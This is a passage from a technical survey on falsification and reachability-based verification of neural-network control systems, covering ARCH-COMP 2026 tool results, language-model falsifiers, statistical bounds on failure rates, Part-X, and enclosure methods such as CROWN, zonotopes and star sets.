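CRLFal, a new entrant in 2026, also uses reinforcement learning. It computes a reward at every step from how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation, because a final robustness value doesn't show which of the learner's many choices mattered. Reinforcement learning can also estimate how close each state is to danger. In *Reinforcement Learning as an Alternative to Reachability Analysis for Falsification*, the learner's estimates for an adaptive cruise controller agreed well with reachability analysis about which starting states could lead to failure.

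#### Following gradients through the network

A tool with access to the system's internals can calculate which small change to the input would bring the run closer to failure. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues rule out gradients because the minimum and maximum operations make the robustness value non-smooth. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, avoid this problem by using a smooth quantity instead. Their method finds the moment when the run comes closest to breaking the requirement and the nearest point that would break it, then reduces the squared distance between them. It approximates the plant and network together by linear equations along the run, then works backwards in time through these equations to calculate how changing the input at each earlier instant would move the state at the critical moment.

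The researchers tested the method on a steam condenser with a neural-network controller. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds, while the steam flow varies between 3.99 and 4.01. Starting from a constant flow of 4, gradient steps alone lowered the robustness value from 0.206 to 0.0003, then stalled just short of a violation. Random search alone and simulated annealing alone failed in all 50 of their trials, at about 600 simulations each. With gradient steps added, both methods succeeded in all 50, after an average of 87 simulations for random search and 62 for annealing.

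The violations were tiny, averaging less than 0.002, which explains why undirected search kept missing them. But the method needs smooth activation functions, so it doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks. The evidence for its advantage comes from a single controller.

#### Asking a language model

A large language model can use the names of a system's inputs, such as "throttle", which numerical methods ignore. GLLMPro, another newcomer to the 2026 competition, sends a language model the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness values of earlier tests. The model proposes up to eight inputs at a time, and the tool discards any that are invalid or repeated before simulating the rest. This approach suits systems whose signals have informative names and whose simulations take long enough to justify using the model.

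### Searching controller B

Controller B, which works except for a spike in its output near x = 0.80, shows how guidance can mislead. The requirement is that |x| never exceed 2, so the robustness value is the minimum of 2 - |x| over the run. Away from the spike, the state halves every period, so |x| is largest at the start and the robustness value is 2 - |x| for a starting state x. This value is 2 in the middle of the initial set and 1 at both ends. At x = 0.80, it is -0.4 because the next state is 2.4.

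The equations show that the value drops below 2 - |x| only for starting states between about 0.792 and 0.808, and nearly all the failures lie between 0.798 and 0.802. Everywhere else, the value falls as x moves away from 0, so a guided search moves towards 1 or -1. Simulated annealing with steps much larger than 0.016 will usually jump over the drop near 0.80 on the way. Bayesian optimisation is no safer, because if it has tried 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the results lie on a straight line and its model will predict 1.2 at 0.80 with little uncertainty. A language model or an engineer would probably also suggest trying the extremes first. Random search doesn't favour the ends, but only about one starting state in 500 fails.

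A tool that can observe the network's neurons can also use their activity to guide the search. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, which keeps any input that produces new behaviour inside the network, even if the robustness value hasn't fallen. It then searches near those inputs for lower robustness values.

In controller B, the three extra neurons that cause the spike are all inactive for a starting state of 0.5 and all active for a starting state of 1. Suppose a search repeatedly halves the interval between these two states to find where the pattern changes. It tries 0.75 (none active), 0.875 (all), 0.8125 (all), 0.78125 (none) and 0.796875 (one). The last is only the seventh simulation, and its robustness value is 0.23 instead of the expected 1.20. An ordinary guided search can take over from there, since the nearest failure is only about 0.001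 away. This method is much harder to use on large networks, because thousands of neurons switch on and off all the time and most new patterns are unrelated to any failure.

### The 2026 competition

Each tool in ARCH-COMP's falsification category had ten trials per requirement, of at most 1,500 simulations each. The table gives the number of successful trials in instance 2 and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those trials. The transmission in AT1 has a conventional controller, and the magnet has a neural one.

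| Tool | Search method | AT1 | Magnet, β = 0.03 | Magnet, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | none | 0 | 10 (277) | 4 (358) |
| ARIsTEO | surrogate model | 0 | 10 (129) | 1 (305) |
| ATheNA | simulated annealing with hand-made scores | 0 | 10 (53) | no result |
| CRLFal | reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | no result | no result |
| ForeSee | tree search and CMA-ES | 8 (473) | 10 (127) | 5 (809) |
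| GLLMPro | language model | 10 (1) | 10 (158) | 10 (170) |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 5 (1,132) | 10 (76) | 0 |

GLLMPro falsified AT1 at its first simulation in every trial, while random search never succeeded. This is less impressive than it looks, because pressing the accelerator and leaving the brake alone is enough to falsify AT1. In the version with ten control points, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to set every control point to one end of its range, so a tool that tried them all would find the counterexample within the budget. FalCAuN, which restricts the inputs to a few values including the extremes, succeeded in all ten trials of instance 1, after 448 simulations.

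Some methods fail even when guided in the right direction, though. ATheNA's team reverse-engineered the models to write extra scores by hand, and its score for AT1 rewarded high throttle and low braking. The tool still failed in all ten attempts, presumably because simulated annealing rarely gets all the input values close enough to their limits.

The magnet is a better test of what these methods can do with a neural controller. At β = 0.03, GLLMPro took about twice as many simulations as ConBO-LS. At β = 0.04, where physical common sense offers no obvious answer, it was the only tool to succeed every time. ConBO-LS had no successes at β = 0.04, partly because its team shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model. Ten trials are too few to distinguish ForeSee's five successes from random search's four. The validator failed to confirm the magnet results of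 ARIsTEO and ATheNA, so those results are less reliable.

GLLMPro also failed in some trials. It falsified CC5, a requirement on the gaps in a line of five cars, in only seven of ten trials, while random search succeeded in all ten after an average of 37 simulations. CRLFal did very well on the transmission with a budget of just 100 simulations per trial, but it has no results on either neural controller.

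No tool falsified the steam condenser requirement in 2026, although Yaghoubi and Fainekos had falsified the same requirement in every trial with gradients in 2018. FReaK, which searches a learned linear model with the help of reachable sets, had also falsified it in all ten trials of instance 1 in 2025, but it didn't take part in 2026. The results therefore depend on which tools enter. Khandait and colleagues sensibly decline to name a winner, noting that some tools need time-consuming tuning for each problem and that several teams submitted only partial results.

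### LLM-Falsifier

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published a second language-model tool, LLM-Falsifier, in September 2026. It asks the model for one input at a time and shows it the ten most recent tests. For each test, the prompt includes some of the output values and the critical time, the moment that determined the robustness value. For the AT1 near miss, for example, the prompt shows that the robustness value of 0.419 came from a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds.

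Running GPT-5 mini on instance 1, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties, when compared with the best 2025 competition tool for each requirement. On six requirements it found a counterexample at the first simulation in every run. FReaK was the best competition tool on 20 of the 21 and succeeded in all ten trials on each of those. LLM-Falsifier was faster on many problems but less reliable. It never falsified four of the requirements, and it falsified the magnet requirement in only one run out of ten, while random search succeeded in all ten after an average of 39 simulations. LLM-Falsifier's budget of 100 simulations, against 1,500 for the other tools, accounts for some of its failures but not for those on the magnet requirement.

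To test the effect of the extra information, the researchers ran a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, with four versions of the prompt. Given only numbered inputs, their ranges and past robustness values, the model falsified AT1 in nine out of ten runs, after an average of 25.2 simulations. When the prompt also included the signal names and the formula, it succeeded in all ten runs, after an average of 1.4 simulations.

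For AT6b, a requirement that involves both engine speed and car speed, the output values made the larger difference, cutting the average from 50.7 simulations to 14.2. The critical time cut it further, to 9.3. But extra information hurt on CC5, where the model succeeded in all ten runs with the bare prompt and in only five after the researchers added the names and the formula.

Comparing tools by the number of simulations also favors those that compute for a long time between simulations. On the transmission, each round with GPT-5 mini took 82 seconds on average. Yaghoubi and Fainekos's random search ran about 600 condenser simulations in 60 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, so one round with the language model would take as long as about 800 simulations of that system. Using the language model to reduce the number of simulations makes sense when each one takes minutes or hours.

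### Have the models seen the answers?

These benchmarks have been public for years. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, warn that public benchmark questions are widely copied online, so language models may have trained on the problems researchers use to test them. A counterexample recalled from training data is as valid as one found by analyzing the controller, but a tool that relies on recall would be much less useful to an engineer with a new, unpublished controller.

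LLM-Falsifier's failures are evidence against explaining its results by memory alone. The condenser and magnet benchmarks are as public as AT1, and the model did badly on both. AT1 can also be solved without memory. An open model with readable reasoning concluded that exceeding the speed limit would take high throttle and low braking, and it proposed that input. This is only suggestive, because the open model isn't the one behind the main results, and a written explanation doesn't prove how a model reached its answer.

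Given the bare prompt, which contains no names or formula, GPT-5 nano found a counterexample to NNx, another requirement for the magnet, at the first simulation in all ten runs. Random search failed in all ten of its trials. The model seems more likely to have begun with a simple guess, such as the midpoint or one end of each range, which random sampling would almost never produce exactly, than to have recognised the benchmark from a few numbered ranges. If so, some of the apparent advantage of language models comes from trying simple values first, and a fairer baseline would do the same before sampling at random.

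The ablation added the signal names and the formula together, so it can't show how much the language model depends on recognising the problem. A test that kept the formula but replaced "throttle" and "speed" with meaningless labels would show this, but nobody ran one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also left out the competition's synthetic models, whose outputs have names like b1 and b2. A program generates these models, so new ones could be made after a language model's training has ended.

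## Confirming a counterexample, and what a failed search shows

A search either finds a run that seems to break the requirement or uses up its budget without finding one. An engineer can't rely on either result straight away. An apparent failure may come from the simulator or a mistake in the set-up. A search that finds no failure supports a numerical conclusion only if it chose its inputs in a particular way.

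### Numerical error and validated simulation

A simulator approximates the solution to the plant's differential equations by advancing the state in small time steps. Each step introduces a small error, and the simulator also rounds every number it stores. These errors rarely matter when a run breaks the requirement by a wide margin, but falsification tools usually stop as soon as the robustness value drops below zero, so many of their counterexamples violate the requirement only narrowly. Yaghoubi and Fainekos give an extreme example from a small nonlinear system with a five-layer network. One of its signals had to settle below 0.1 within 7 seconds of rising above zero. The run they found violates this requirement with a robustness value of -0.00000077, so a slightly different step size could make it pass.

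Validated simulation removes this doubt. The tool starts from the failing state, or a tiny box around it, and computes a set guaranteed to contain the true state at each moment despite rounding and step errors. If the whole set is inside the unsafe region at some moment, so is the true state, and the failure is certain for this model. If the requirement is to reach a goal, the failure is certain when the whole set stays outside the goal until the time limit. Reachability analysis uses the same calculation, but following one run is much easier because the set starts out extremely small.

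CORA applies this check to any ordinary simulation that breaks the requirement. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the JuliaReach team skips the ordinary simulation and applies the set-based analysis to a starting point it has chosen.

Controller B shows when the difference matters. Suppose numerical errors could shift the state by up to 0.00001 before the controller reads it. From a start of 0.80, the next state is then between 2.398 and 2.4, so it must exceed the limit of 2. From a start of 0.802, an ordinary simulation gives 2.001, also above the limit, but the steep side of the spike multiplies the error by about 200. The enclosure runs from 1.999 to 2.003, so this run may or may not fail. It then makes sense to look nearby for a counterexample with a larger margin, such as the one at 0.80.

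### What the competition's validators caught

Validated simulation requires the plant's equations, so it can't be used on a black-box Simulink model. The usual check is to have someone else replay the run. A replay may repeat the original numerical error if it uses the same solver, but it catches human mistakes, which are probably more common.

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP began validating results independently in 2021. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*, admit that they hadn't managed to cross-check the results systematically and that readers couldn't trust them entirely. Ernst (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021*, explains that a team may mistranslate the requirement into its tool's format, use a different version of the model or of MATLAB, or choose other solver settings. The robustness values also came from four different programs. Ernst (2022),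 in *ARCH-COMP 2022*, reports that the validation caught mismatched model versions and small errors in the formal requirements.

The 2026 validator checked that each input stayed within its permitted range, that the run violated the requirement, and that the reported robustness value was consistent with the verdict. Khandait and colleagues explain two of the cases where it did not confirm a result.

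FalCAuN, the tool that learns a finite table of the system's behaviour, reported falsifying CC4 in all ten trials with freely chosen inputs. CC4 concerns the gap between the last two of five cars. It requires that, at every moment in the first 65 seconds, a 5-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 begins within the next 30 seconds. FalCAuN placed its control points 5 seconds apart on this model, and it misses some of what happens between them. Suppose the gap is at least 8 only from second 1 to second 9. This stretch is long enough, but of the readings at 0, 5 and 10 seconds, only the one at 5 is at least 8, so a tool that relies on the readings would miss the stretch. The current version also uses the highest and lowest values between control points, which prevents this error for simple requirements but not for those that, like CC4, nest one time condition inside another.

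In the second case, the validator rejected some of ARIsTEO's counterexamples because of rounding in the saved files. AFC27, a requirement on an engine's fuel controller, allows only throttle angles below 61.2 degrees, and the rejected inputs contained an angle of exactly 61.2. The team's original values were all slightly lower, but the export to a text file had rounded them up. The organisers had limited the number of digits to keep the files small. Searches often end up at the edge of the permitted range, so anyone who saves a counterexample should keep every digit.

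Rejecting a counterexample leaves it unknown whether the system is safe, as it was before the search. The validator couldn't check some results because it didn't yet support the competition's F-16 aircraft model or its synthetic models.

### What clean random runs show

If a search finds no failure at all, the conclusion depends on how it picked its inputs. The easiest case is uniform random search. Let p be the failing share, the fraction of the searched space whose runs break the requirement. An input picked uniformly at random passes with probability 1 - p. If the picks are independent, n of them all pass with probability

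(1 - p)ⁿ.

Suppose that all n runs have passed. A large p would make this very unlikely, so the analyst can rule out every p for which the probability is below 5%. The borderline value satisfies (1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3 and the natural logarithm of 1 - p is about -p when p is small. For 1,500 clean runs, it gives an upper bound of 0.20%.

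The 5% means that if the failing share were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the share is below the bound. That probability would also depend on how plausible a small share was before the test.

The share of initial states from which Controller B fails is known, so it can be compared with the bound. Nearly all of these states lie within 0.002 of 0.80, a region that makes up 0.2% of the initial set.

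| Random runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failing share | Probability that controller B passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.37 |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.000000002 |

An engineer who stopped after 100 runs would probably miss the defect. The bound would still be correct, since 0.2% is less than 2.95%, but a controller that satisfies it could be dangerous.

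The bound requires no knowledge of the plant or the network, and it is the same whether an input has one number or forty. But it shrinks slowly. Reducing it to one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, and no number of runs brings it to zero. On AT1, the car's speed limit, the ten unsuccessful random searches of instance 2 total 15,000 clean runs, which gives a bound of 0.02%, even though holding the accelerator down breaks the requirement.

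The test runs must also be new to the controller. Suppose a test finds failures, and the engineer retrains the network on them and then repeats the same 1,500 runs. A clean result would be weak evidence about the rest of the space, because the training targeted inputs in the test. A fresh random sample avoids this problem.

### Why the bound doesn't cover guided searches

The formula (1 - p)ⁿ assumes that each run fails with probability p, regardless of earlier runs. A guided search uses earlier results to choose where to sample next, so its samples aren't independent and don't cover the space evenly.

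On controller B, a guided search may spend nearly all its simulations close to 1 or -1, where the probability of failure is zero rather than 0.2%. The search would produce 1,500 clean runs whether or not the spike at 0.80 existed, so those runs are no evidence against it. Applying the 3/n rule to them would give an unjustified bound of 0.20%.

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Part-X* that almost all black-box search methods have this problem, because they get their speed from sampling some regions more than others. They consider it a major obstacle to using falsification in certification, where people usually need to know what to conclude when the tests find no counterexample.

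A simple remedy is to divide the budget. An engineer with 1,500 simulations could use 1,000 for a guided search and 500 for uniform random sampling. If everything passes, the 500 random runs give a bound of 0.6%. The guided runs don't improve this number, but they offer a better chance of finding a failure if one exists.

### Part-X

Part-X, the method Pedrielli and colleagues propose, uses the same simulations to search for counterexamples and to estimate the failing share, with a lower and an upper bound.

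Part-X begins with the whole search space as one box and simulates a few inputs spread across it, 20 in the competition. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model used in Bayesian optimisation, to their robustness values. The model's predictions become less certain farther from the tested inputs. Part-X uses the model to choose another 20 inputs where a low robustness value seems likely, simulates them, and updates the model.

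Next, Part-X estimates the lowest and highest robustness values plausible anywhere in the box. It classifies the box as satisfying the requirement if even the lowest value is above zero, and as violating it if even the highest is below zero. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half along a randomly chosen dimension and repeats the procedure on each half with a separate model. It keeps running some simulations in boxes it has already classified, mostly where failure is most likely according to the model, and reopens a box if the new results contradict its label. It stops when it has classified every box, when the remaining ones are too small to cut, or when the budget runs out. The basic estimate of the failing share is the volume of the violating boxes divided by the total volume.

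Using many local models has an advantage over using one because each can fit its own smaller box. A single Gaussian process of this kind assumes that the robustness value varies at about the same rate throughout the space, and it fits sudden jumps poorly.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, though. The proofs require the robustness value to be smooth within each of a collection of regions and the parameters of the Gaussian process to be known. But the algorithm has to estimate at least some of those parameters from the same few simulations. The first model must also pass a cross-validation test, which checks its predictions against results left out of the fit.

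Part-X could misjudge Controller B even if the controller satisfied the smoothness assumption. Suppose the first 20 starting states are spread out so that one falls in each interval of width 0.1 between -1 and 1. The robustness value departs from its regular pattern only between about 0.792 and 0.808, and all 20 states miss this stretch with a probability of about 85%. Their values then lie between 1 and 2, far above zero, and give the model no evidence of a dip. Part-X could classify the whole interval as safe and report a failing share of zero. Random sampling with the 3/n rule can miss the spike just as easily, but after 20 clean runs its upper bound would be 14%, which reflects the remaining uncertainty much better.

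### Part-X in the competition

Part-X is the only method in the 2026 falsification category with bounds on the failing share. Its estimates are the same as those in the 2022 report, so they come from the method as its team ran it then, with 2,000 simulations per trial. The organisers declined to analyse the estimates in depth in either year.

AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. For the same car and requirement, the result depended on the shape of the inputs. With smoothly interpolated throttle and brake signals, Part-X found no failure in ten trials and estimated the failing share as exactly 0. With signals that stay constant between jumps, it found a failure in every trial, after 13 simulations on average, and its 95% interval for the failing share was 22% to 59%. Presumably, a sudden jump in the throttle can force the gearbox out of first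 gear too soon, while a smooth curve rarely does. The failing share therefore depends on both the system and the set of inputs, and reporting only the 0 would be misleading.

CCx requires all four gaps in the line of five cars to stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. With smooth inputs, Part-X falsified it in nine of ten trials, yet its interval for the share of failing inputs was 0 to 0. With piecewise-constant inputs, it falsified CCx in all ten trials, and the interval was again 0 to 0. If the robustness value changes continuously around a violation, nearby inputs must fail too, so the share can't be exactly zero. Without that continuity, a single failing input could be consistent with a share of zero, because one point has no volume.

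Random search provides an independent check. If a fraction p of inputs fail, random search needs 1/p simulations on average to find the first failure, so its results give a rough estimate of p. The five-car model suits this check because the rules for instance 2 prescribe the inputs exactly, with 20 constant segments each for the throttle and brake.

| Requirement | Part-X's 95% interval | Share implied by random search |
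|---|---|---|
| CC1 | 28% to 89% | 6% |
| CC2 | 23% to 100% | 8% |
| CC3 | 12% to 100% | 5% |
| CC5 | 21% to 59% | 3% |
| CCx | 0% to 0% | 0.07% |

For CCx, random search succeeded in six of ten trials, or about once in every 1,400 simulations. The estimates in the last column are uncertain by a factor of about two because each comes from only ten trials, but this isn't enough to bring any of them inside Part-X's interval. Part-X's own runs also suggest that its interval for CC1 is too high. If at least 28% of inputs broke CC1, Part-X's evenly spread first samples should have included a failure within about four simulations on average, but it took 17.6 to find one.

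These intervals therefore don't seem to have 95% coverage, probably because the search space is so large. Each input has 40 dimensions, 20 segments for each of two pedals, but a budget of 2,000 simulations is enough for only about 50 boxes. Part-X can therefore cut each box along just a few dimensions, and the models' predictions remain very uncertain almost everywhere. The competition counts an input toward the failing share when a chosen quantile of its predicted robustness is below zero. If that quantile is a low one, inputs could count as failing just because their predictions are uncertain, which could explain the estimates that are too high. On CCx, the failures are rare enough for the models to miss them.

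Part-X may well do better with a few inputs, where the boxes can become small. Its developers tested it on standard mathematical functions and on the F-16 model, which has only three uncertain starting angles. With dozens of dimensions, plain random sampling and the 3/n rule are cruder but safer.

### The steam condenser

The steam condenser's controller is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. No tool that reported results in 2026 found a violation of the condenser's pressure requirement. Part-X's upper bound on the share of inputs that violate the requirement was 0 for smooth inputs and 0.0027% for piecewise-constant ones. From these results alone, a reader might conclude that the controller meets the requirement.

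A failed search does not show that no counterexample exists, as Yaghoubi and Fainekos demonstrated in 2018 using gradients. The same method produced S-TaLiRo's 50 successes in 50 trials at the 2019 competition, where all the other tools failed in every trial, so that result adds little independent support.

A year later, a tool called zlscheck provided better confirmation. Its developers rewrote the competition's models by hand in another programming language so that they could calculate gradients exactly. They then replayed each counterexample on the original Simulink model and discarded any that didn't violate the requirement there too. *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) records that zlscheck falsified the condenser requirement in all 50 trials with freely chosen inputs, after about two simulations on average. In 2021, Breach succeeded in 48 of 50 trials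 without using gradients, by searching over regular pulses in the steam flow.

The evidence is weaker for instance 2, which allows only inputs with 20 constant segments of equal length. Every tool failed on it in 2019. In 2020, ARIsTEO reported a violation at the first simulation in all 50 trials, but the competition did not yet independently validate results. ARIsTEO had reported the same perfect score for freely chosen inputs, and Ernst shows that that score fell to zero in 2021, after changes to the tool. The 2020 result for constant segments may therefore have been an error, and it is unclear whether such inputs can break the requirement.

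The condenser also shows that failing inputs can be extremely rare and still be easy to reach by following the gradient. Yaghoubi and Fainekos's unsuccessful random searches add up to about 30,000 runs without a failure. If these runs were all independent, the upper bound on the share of inputs that fail would be 0.01%. Using the gradient, zlscheck found a failing input after two simulations.

### From the failing share to the probability of failure

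Pedrielli and colleagues suggest that the failing share helps engineers understand how likely a system is to fail. This is true only if every input in the searched space is equally likely to occur, which is seldom the case. If real conditions x follow a probability density q(x), the probability of failure in one run is

∫ q(x) dx, taken over all failing x.

The failing share equals the failure probability when q is uniform. For controller B, both are 0.2%. Its failing share stays the same under other distributions of the starting state, but its failure probability changes. The failure probability is about 0.004% if the starting states follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and about 16% if another part of the machine usually leaves the state near 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

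Input signals make the difference even larger. In the transmission model, a random test can press the accelerator and the brake hard at the same time and change both abruptly every few seconds. Hardly anyone drives like that, so if 5% of random tests violate a requirement, it doesn't follow that one journey in twenty would. Random tests can also underestimate how often violations occur, which is more dangerous. Drivers often hold the accelerator down on an open road, but tests that choose an independent random value for each segment almost never do this.

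To estimate the probability of failure in use, an engineer must draw the test conditions from a realistic distribution, for example one based on recorded journeys. The 3/n rule then applies to the probability of failure per run. However, the recordings may not include rare conditions, and running more simulations from the same distribution can't show whether they do.

The number of runs in service matters too. A machine that starts 100 times a day could fail once every five days on average without exceeding a failure bound of 0.20% per run.

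Neither number helps much when someone is trying to cause a failure. The malicious driver in Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues' study chooses when to brake to cause a failure, rather than at random from normal traffic. An attacker with a simulator can run the same kind of search as the engineer and use any counterexample it finds, however small the share of cases that fail.

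## Proving safety by enclosing every reachable state

To rule out every counterexample, an engineer needs an argument that covers all starting states and input signals. Reachability analysis provides one by sending a set of states, called the enclosure, through the feedback loop instead of a single state.

### The loop, one control period at a time

The calculation follows the same loop as a simulation, with sets in place of single states:

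1. Start with the initial set as the current enclosure, R.
2. Enclose the network's outputs over R. The result must contain the command N(x) for every state x in R.
3. Enclose the plant's motion over one control period, from every state in R and with the command held constant. This gives a set that covers the whole period and a smaller one for its last instant.
4. Check the requirement. For a safety requirement, the set for the whole period must not touch the unsafe region.
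5. Make the set for the last instant the new R, and repeat from step 2 until the time limit.

For the cruise control problem, this takes 50 rounds.

The proof is by induction. At time zero, R is the initial set, so it contains every possible state. If R contains every possible state at the start of a period, steps 2 and 3 ensure that the new R contains every possible state at the end. The argument holds however much larger R is than the set of possible states, as long as it contains all of them.

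Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write the verdict as a formula. Let R₀ to R_N be the enclosures, A_t the set to avoid at step t, and G the goal. Then "verified" means

R_N ⊆ G, and R_t ∩ A_t = ∅ for every t from 0 to N.

Their plant moves in discrete steps, but for one that moves continuously, the second condition has to use the set for the whole period, as in step 4. The verdict then covers every run of the model from the initial set, under every disturbance within the stated bounds, at every moment up to the time limit. It involves no probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how rare a starting state is.

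### Enclosing the network's output

Step 2 requires a set that contains the network's output for infinitely many inputs. Several methods can compute one, and controller A is small enough to try them all by hand. Its initial set is [-1, 1], and since x' = 0.5x, the true set after one period is [-0.5, 0.5].

#### Intervals

Interval arithmetic replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. It adds two intervals by adding their lower limits and adding their upper limits. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the limits, and a ReLU turns any negative limit into zero. For x between -1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x) are both between 0 and 1, so the command u = -0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(-x) is between -0.5 and 0.5. The next state is x + u, so it lies in [-1.5, 1.5].

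This interval is three times as wide as the true range, even though the interval for u is exact. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5 at the same time, but the controller outputs -0.5 at x = 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't track how u depends on x, so it includes every combination of their values.

#### Linear bounds

CROWN, a widely used method, keeps this connection by bounding the output with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and h. If l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if h is at most 0, its output is always zero. Only a neuron with l below 0 and h above 0 needs an approximation:

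αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z - l)/(h - l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower bound is a line through the origin with slope α.

In controller A, both neurons have l = -1 and h = 1, so the upper bound is 0.5z + 0.5. To bound x' = x - 0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(-x) from above, CROWN uses the lower line for ReLU(x), because of the minus sign, and the upper line for ReLU(-x):

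x' ≤ x - 0.5αx + 0.5(0.5 - 0.5x) = (0.75 - 0.5α)x + 0.25.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 - 0.5α. The upper limit is therefore 1.0 for α = 0, 0.75 for α = 0.5, and 0.5 for α = 1. The lower limits are the negatives of these, so α = 1 gives the exact set.

α-CROWN is CROWN with a search for good slopes. It adjusts a separate α for each neuron by following the gradient of the final bound. This search can't make the result unsound, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. If it goes badly, the enclosure is just larger than it could have been.

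In a network with several layers, CROWN starts from the output and replaces one layer at a time with its linear bounds, until only the inputs remain. A linear function over a box is easy to minimise by setting each variable to the end of its range that gives the lower value. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN uses this method to prove statements of the form F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. For the upper limit on controller A, F would be 2 - x'. With α = 1, F is at least 1.75 - 0.25x, which is never below 1.5.

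The best choice of α also depends on whether the bound is for the command or the next state. The same lines give an upper limit of 0.5 + 0.5α for the command alone, so α = 0 gives the tightest limit on the command but the loosest on the next state. Choosing α to minimize the range of commands, before considering the plant, therefore gives the wrong slope for bounding the next state.

#### Zonotopes

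A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding several fixed directions to a centre, each direction multiplied by its own number ε that ranges from -1 to 1. In two dimensions, boxes, parallelograms and some hexagons are zonotopes. A network's weighted sums map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative needs a new ε to represent the uncertainty it introduces.

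For controller A, ReLU(z) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5, so

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ and ReLU(-x) = -0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂.

Inserting these into the plant gives x' = 0.5x + 0.125(ε₂ - ε₁), which lies in [-0.75, 0.75]. The 0.5x term is exact. The extra 0.25 on each side arises because the zonotope lets ε₁ and ε₂ vary independently, although both equal 2|x| - 1 and so should cancel.

Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of these numbers, so the sets can have curved edges. With a quadratic approximation, ReLU(x) becomes 0.5x + 0.5x² + 0.0625 + 0.0625ε₁. The squared terms of the two neurons cancel, and the next state lies in [-0.5625, 0.5625].

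#### Star sets

A star set also consists of a centre and several directions, but any list of linear inequalities may restrict the multipliers. A flat cut therefore divides a star set into two smaller star sets. When a neuron's input can have either sign, an exact method cuts the set where the input is zero. The ReLU is linear on each side, so neither part needs an approximation. For controller A, the part from 0 to 1 maps to [0, 0.5] and the part from -1 to 0 maps to [-0.5, 0], which together make up the true set.

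Every such neuron can double the number of parts, so NNV, a tool based on star sets, first tries methods that need less computation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that, for single passes through a network, NNV starts with a loose approximation, then tries a tighter one, and finally uses the exact method where possible. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) point out in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* that NNV's reachable sets for a closed loop are exact only if the plant is linear.

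#### The results side by side

| Enclosure | Command alone | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [-0.5, 0.5] | [-1.5, 1.5] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [-0.5, 0.5] | [-1, 1] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | [-0.75, 0.75] | [-0.75, 0.75] |
| Zonotope | [-0.75, 0.75] | [-0.75, 0.75] |
| Polynomial zonotope, quadratic | [-0.5625, 0.5625] | [-0.5625, 0.5625] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [-1, 1] | [-0.5, 0.5] |
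| Exact star sets | [-0.5, 0.5] | [-0.5, 0.5] |

Linear bounds with a well-chosen α are more precise than both kinds of zonotope here, but they may not be on another network. All the enclosures are tight enough to prove that |x| stays below 2 for one period. After a second period, intervals give [-2.25, 2.25], which is too wide to prove this.

Interval arithmetic gives a much looser enclosure for controller B because the three extra neurons have large weights that nearly cancel, and intervals can't represent the cancellation. The computed range for the next state is [-81.5, 81.5], while the true range is [-0.5, 2.4]. This enclosure is almost useless, but it contains 2.4, as every sound enclosure must. A sound tool therefore can't return "verified" for this controller, even though a guided search that heads for 1 or -1 can easily miss the failures near 0.80.

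### Enclosing the plant's motion

Few differential equations have solutions that can be written down exactly, so the plant also needs an approximation with a guaranteed error. The most common one is the Taylor model, a polynomial plus an error interval. For example, for angles θ between -0.5 and 0.5,

sin θ = θ - θ³/6 + e, where e is between -0.0003 and 0.0003.

For a plant, the polynomial's variables are the starting state, the command and the time since the last decision. Because time is a variable, a single Taylor model covers every moment of the control period, as step 4 requires.

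To find a large enough error interval, a tool can guess one and test it. The true solution satisfies

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s), u) ds.

The tool inserts the polynomial plus the guessed interval into the right-hand side. If the result stays within the guess, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution does too. Otherwise, the tool tries a larger interval or a shorter time step.

Higher powers reduce the error but take longer to compute. JuliaReach users can set the highest power separately for time and for the state variables. For cruise control, the JuliaReach team used powers up to the fifth for time but only the first for the state variables.

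#### Joining the two enclosures

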